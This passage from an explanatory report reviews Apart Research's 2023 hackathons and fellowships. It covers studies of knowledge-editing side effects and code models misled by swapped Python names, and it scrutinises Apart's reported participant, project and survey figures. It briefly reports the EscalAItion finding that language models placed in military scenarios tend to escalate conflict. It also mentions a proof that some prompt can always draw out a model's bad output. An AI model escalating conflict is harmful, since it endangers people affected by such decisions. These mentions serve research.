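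The new version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of the question. The model now reads that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before it has to name Montesquieu's. The main score is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the edited one. For GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the scores were:

| Version of GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
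|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Edited with ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Edited with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Edited by restricted further training | 0.79 | 0.54 |

On the old test, all three techniques looked nearly harmless. Even the unedited model scored lower on the new test, probably because language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so editing doesn't explain the whole drop. But scores fell far more for models edited with ROME and MEMIT. Further training had fewer side effects, although earlier research had found that it works less well when someone rephrases the question.

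This score considers only two possible answers. An edit could also make the model more likely to say "Vatican", for example, and the score would miss it. The team therefore added a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the edit:

Σ *P*(*w*) log(*P*(*w*)/*P*\*(*w*))

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* in the unedited model and *P*\*(*w*) is its probability in the edited one. The sum is zero if the edit changed nothing. For ROME on GPT-J, the sum was about five times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact, and for MEMIT it was about eleven times as large.

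Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested only one edit at a time and did not test conversations. They also found the problem by inspecting examples by hand, which is slow and could easily miss other kinds of failure. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2023, a companion volume to the main proceedings of a leading conference on language technology. This is a stronger publication than a workshop paper.

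Later research supports the central result. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that after GPT-J was edited with ROME, it wrongly gave the edited answer in more than half of the test cases that mentioned the edited subject.

How to measure side effects is less settled. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) finds that, on another common test, an unedited Llama 3 model agreed with the official answers to only about a third of the questions. If a model didn't give the official answer before an edit, its failure to give it afterward is not evidence of damage. This objection also applies to the main CounterFact+ score, which relies on official answers, but not to the second measure, which compares the edited model with its own earlier behaviour.

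### Swapped names in Python

Kran also cited a paper on computer code, *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, as an example of Apart's published research, though its link to Apart was looser. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) designed their test in the format of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a separate contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. They thanked Apart for money towards the use of OpenAI's models and for personal support to Miceli-Barone, but didn't mention a hackathon. They downloaded their data on 16 December 2022, the day Apart's testing hackathon opened, which may be a coincidence. None of the four listed Apart as an affiliation, although Barez was its chief technology officer.

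The test relied on the fact that the programming language Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions. Normally `len` measures the length of something and `print` displays something. After the line `len, print = print, len`, each name does the other's job, so the rest of the program has to swap them too. The team took 1,000 functions from public code and put a swap in front of each. It then checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the original function, which was now wrong, or to a corrected version.

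Every model chose the wrong version every time. In two families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, larger models tended to be more confident in the wrong answer. Most models trained specifically on code showed no clear trend with size.

The team couldn't get probabilities from the newer chat models, so it showed them both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models were right 10 to 18% of the time and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were consistently picking the code that looked normal.

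Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that the models relied on surface patterns in code and lacked a deep understanding of it. The experiment clearly shows that familiar code could override an explicit instruction, but one unusual trick is limited evidence about understanding in general. The trends with size are also uncertain, since each family had only a few models. All the models date from early 2023 or before, so the scores don't show how later systems would perform. The paper, like the one on editing, appeared in the Findings of ACL 2023.

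### EscalAItion

Unlike Foote's and Hoelscher-Obermaier's projects, EscalAItion went from hackathon to acceptance within 2023. It began at the multi-agent event with the Cooperative AI Foundation. The team placed language models in military scenarios and found that the models tended to escalate the conflict. After more research, the team had the paper accepted at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on multi-agent security.

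*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) deals with the same problem and is probably the fuller version of the project. A later paper on the subject, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), cites it.

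## What Apart reported about 2023 and what the figures show

Apart does not appear to have published a separate annual review of 2023. The main public record is a weekly newsletter, which stopped in the spring, and three funding requests, one from mid-2023 and two from around the end of the year. Apart wrote the requests to persuade donors, so they present it favorably.

The newsletter summarised new AI safety research and listed jobs, courses and Apart's own events. It was running by 16 December 2022, the date of an issue included in *Apart Research*, a list of forum posts on LessWrong. In early April 2023, Apart Research announced a new design, a Spanish edition and a break from YouTube. Issue 28, published in late April, covered, among other things, a proof that if a language model has even a small chance of producing bad output, there is always a prompt that can draw it out.

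Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *Apart Research*, still showed issue 28 as the latest in 2026, so Apart seems to have stopped publishing the newsletter three issues after redesigning it. There is no running account of the last eight months of 2023, which partly explains why so many of that year's hackathons are hard to identify.

### The totals

In the middle of the year, Apart Research reported its totals since November 2022. Around the end of the year, Apart Research updated them and gave separate figures for 2023:

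| | November 2022 to mid-2023 | November 2022 to late 2023 | 2023 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Participants | Over 900 | 1,248 | Over 1,000 |
| Projects | 168 | 209 | Over 170 |

The year-end project figures are consistent with each other. The two 2022 hackathons that Apart counted had 25 and 11 entries, and subtracting these from 209 leaves 173.

Judging by the same subtraction, Apart's participant count probably included everyone who signed up, not only those who made a submission. About 210 people signed up for those two events, and about 104 of them submitted something. Subtracting all 210 from the total of 1,248 leaves 1,038, which fits "more than 1000". Subtracting only the 104 leaves 1,144, which Apart would more likely have called "more than 1,100". Apart may also have counted people again each time they came back.

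There were 1,248 participants and 209 projects, or about six participants per project. If teams kept to the five-member limit that Apart set in March, the projects had at most 1,045 authors, so at least 203 participants submitted nothing. The number who submitted nothing was probably much higher, because teams in late 2022 averaged just under three members. At that rate, about 600 people would have produced the 209 projects, a little under half of the participants and similar to the share at the 2022 events.

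Apart also seems to have received fewer projects per hackathon as the year went on. The second set of totals has six more hackathons than the first but only 41 more projects, or about seven per hackathon, compared with 13 before. The multi-agent event, which was probably one of the six, had 21 entries, leaving 20 for the other five. Apart's numbering of the events suggests that it had held fewer than 13 hackathons by mid-2023. If so, the fall was even steeper, unless the project total was also too high.

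Apart's figures for the Lab are harder to reconcile. The Lab had taken on 24 fellows, 10 of whom had finished their research. In one part of the year-end application, Apart reported three papers accepted at NeurIPS, ACL and ICLR, with five more under review. Further down, it wrote that fellows had published six papers, including those three. Both statements can be true if fellows had put the other three online before any conference or workshop accepted them. Apart also called the three accepted papers "conference papers", although two appeared at workshops.

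Apart sent a second application to ACX Grants, a funding programme that the blogger Scott Alexander runs. In it, Apart reported seven papers under review instead of five. Two fellows who had been "on track" to secure research positions at Oxford had now secured them, and another had become a contractor at METR. This application links to the other one, so Apart probably wrote it later, and the differences may just reflect progress between the two.

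That doesn't explain everything, because the two applications also differ on who led Apart. The ACX one lists Barez as co-director and Hoelscher-Obermaier as research lead, while the other lists Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-director and leaves Barez out. Perhaps Apart edited the Manifund page afterwards.

### What the surveys measured

Apart reported a "net promoter score" of 8.7 out of 10 in mid-2023 and 8.6 at the end of the year. A net promoter score is normally calculated by asking customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a company, then subtracting the percentage who answered 6 or less from the percentage who answered 9 or 10. The score therefore runs from -100 to 100, so Apart's figures must be average answers instead.

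The average is still good, but it doesn't show how many people were unhappy. If 60% of participants answered 9 and the rest answered 8, the average would be 8.6 and the net promoter score 60. If 65% answered 10 and the other 35% answered 6, the average would be the same, but the net promoter score would be only 30.

Participants also estimated how much the weekend had changed their chance of working on AI safety. Apart Research reported the average change as a "9.15% increase" in mid-2023 and as 9.15 percentage points at the end of the year. A 9.15% increase would raise a 20% chance to about 22%, while 9.15 points would raise it to about 29%. Apart probably meant points both times. The average is also unlikely to have stayed the same to two decimal places after six more hackathons, so Apart seems to have reused the earlier result.

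Eighty percent of participants said the hackathon was at least twice as valuable to them as what they would otherwise have done with the time. Apart grouped these answers as "2x-10x or greater", so most could have been close to two or close to ten.

Apart did not report how many people answered the survey. People who gave up on Saturday were probably less likely to fill it in on Sunday night than those who had just finished a project. Response rates can be low even among people who attend in person. At the 2026 site in Colombia, 33 people came, 25 submitted a report, and 16 answered Apart's survey afterwards, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*.

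Apart had no comparison group either. Interest in AI safety was growing quickly in the year after ChatGPT's release, and some participants would have become more interested without a hackathon. Apart could have asked the same question of people who signed up but never took part. They were probably less keen to begin with, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but it would have given some idea of the general trend.

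The most useful evidence would have been what participants did a year or two later. Yashvardhan Sharma, one of the donors on Manifund, advised Apart to track their careers. Kran replied that people had gone on to jobs at ARC Evals, Oxford and Apart itself, but that Apart had lacked the capacity to follow everyone and its data were not comprehensive. This is understandable, since Apart had the equivalent of two full-time staff for much of 2023. Without complete data, nobody can say what share of the year's participants went into AI safety.

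### What donors and fellows thought

Renan Araujo, who had run a site in Brazil, gave $5,000 to the mid-2023 request, a tenth of the money Araujo had available to give. Araujo thought the hackathon was high quality and hoped Apart would find talented people more cheaply than other programmes, but was less sure about the research they produced. Araujo thought Apart might be putting too much effort into publishing the research if it wasn't very good, but also that outside reviewers would give the teams feedback and the chance of a publication would attract participants. Araujo didn't see the research as the main benefit and asked for the opinion of someone more technical.

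In his reply on the same page from Apart Research, Kran pointed readers to the projects and papers and said the judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the quality, given how short the hackathons were. That doesn't quite answer Araujo, because a project can be impressive for a weekend and still not be worth publishing. The judges' written comments from January and February describe some strong experiments and some serious mistakes. None of the other commenters assessed the research. Robertson, the London host, mentioned that OpenAI's blog had cited one team's work, but didn't name the team.

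Two other donors relied on what they had heard, so their support adds little to Araujo's first-hand account. Sharma mostly deferred to Araujo, and Anton Makiievskyi had "heard great things about Esben" and thought the hackathons were cheap.

By the end of the year, Apart needed much more money. It wanted $164,000 to keep going for six months and another $84,000 to grow. It asked ACX Grants for $59,000, enough for six months of running and research costs but no salaries, and estimated its chance of success with the grant at 78%.

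Alexander gave the full amount in early 2024. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024*, he joked, "After this I'm sticking to my rule against AI alignment projects, honest." He didn't explain why he chose Apart. He had passed on several other alignment projects because he couldn't evaluate them fully, so presumably someone had looked into this one. Makiievskyi also helped fund that round of grants, so the two decisions were not completely independent.

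One reviewer, whom Apart's reply does not name, asked whether Apart was exaggerating, and how anyone could know that a fellow who later got a job at Oxford wouldn't have found something equally good without Apart. Apart answered that all its numbers were correct. It also reported that fellows had spent most of their time in job interviews discussing their Lab projects, and that one interviewer had called the programme a strong part of a fellow's CV. Apart admitted that it was harder to show that fellows couldn't have written their papers alone, because it had only the fellows' own opinion on this.

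The fellows' testimonials are warm and fairly specific. An undergraduate with little academic experience wrote that Apart had helped turn a rough hackathon entry into a polished conference paper. Another fellow, who was changing careers, knew little about AI when they came to a hackathon and found the weekend tough. This fellow was grateful for the free help and had not yet found a job in AI safety, but expected to owe any future one to the Lab. Apart chose which testimonials to publish, so they show that some people benefited a great deal, but not how common this was.

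### How the later record compares

For the first half of 2024, Apart aimed to attract 1,000 new hackathon participants and take on 30 fellows that spring. No separate count for those six months was found. By November 2025, Apart reported over 5,000 participants, 45 hackathons, 485 projects and 105 fellows. Since the end of 2023, it had added an average of roughly 980 participants and 21 fellows every six months. Over that period, Apart came close to its target rate for participants but fell well short of it for fellows.

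The number of projects grew much more slowly than the number of participants. Apart gained at least 3,750 participants over those two years but only 276 projects, or nearly 14 participants per project. The participant total may include more than 1,000 people from a large event that was taking place as Apart wrote. Without them, the ratio would still be about ten, compared with six in 2023. If Apart was still counting sign-ups, a smaller share of people were finishing projects.

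By October 2026, Apart Research's *About* page listed over 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects, so Apart had received more than twice as many projects in a year as in the previous three. The page also listed over 60 publications, although Apart had counted 22 peer-reviewed papers early in the year. The larger number probably includes papers without peer review, as the 2023 count of six papers also seems to.

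The record on careers also improved. By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no AI experience, had become a research lead at the company Martian and written five papers. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Apart fellowship had saved 1.5 to 2 years. Apart didn't give the dates of their fellowships, so it isn't clear how much of this can be credited to 2023. Apart also acknowledged that it had tracked few of the people at local sites, so the gap Sharma had pointed out remained.

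Funders had mixed views. Open Philanthropy, which first supported the hackathons in December 2022, gave another $161,280 in January 2025 for monthly events, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. But later that year another fund turned Apart down, and it had to ask the public for money. Apart had let its newsletter lapse in 2023. In a 2025 forum reply to a donor, Kran wrote that Apart should have told the AI safety community more about its impact and had underestimated how much anecdotes mattered to funders (Apart Research, 2025).

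Araujo's question about quality remains the hardest to answer, but a judge's account helps. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes scoring entries at an Apart hackathon in September 2026. The event drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, more than all 19 hackathons up to the end of 2023 combined. Judges scored each report from 1 to 5 for impact, execution and presentation. Apart's public guidelines defined 3 as solid hackathon work and reserved 5 for at most 5 to 10% of projects.

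Schipper judged eight reports and thought two of them "stood up properly", which Schipper considered normal for a weekend. The average execution score was 2.38. This is a small sample from one judge, and the 2023 entries may have been better or worse. But a few good projects among many weaker ones is consistent with what the judges wrote in 2023.

Schipper also tested whether the scores were consistent. Before opening any report, Schipper copied out the guidelines and wrote a fixed set of questions, then recorded a one-sentence reason for each project's scores. Schipper used a short program to compare the scores for the first four reports with those for the last four. The average presentation score rose from 2.50 to 3.25, either because the later reports were clearer or because Schipper had become more lenient. After rereading the first four, Schipper decided that two of them deserved higher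 scores. In 2023, when many projects had only one or two peer ratings, a shift of that size could easily have changed a project's rank.
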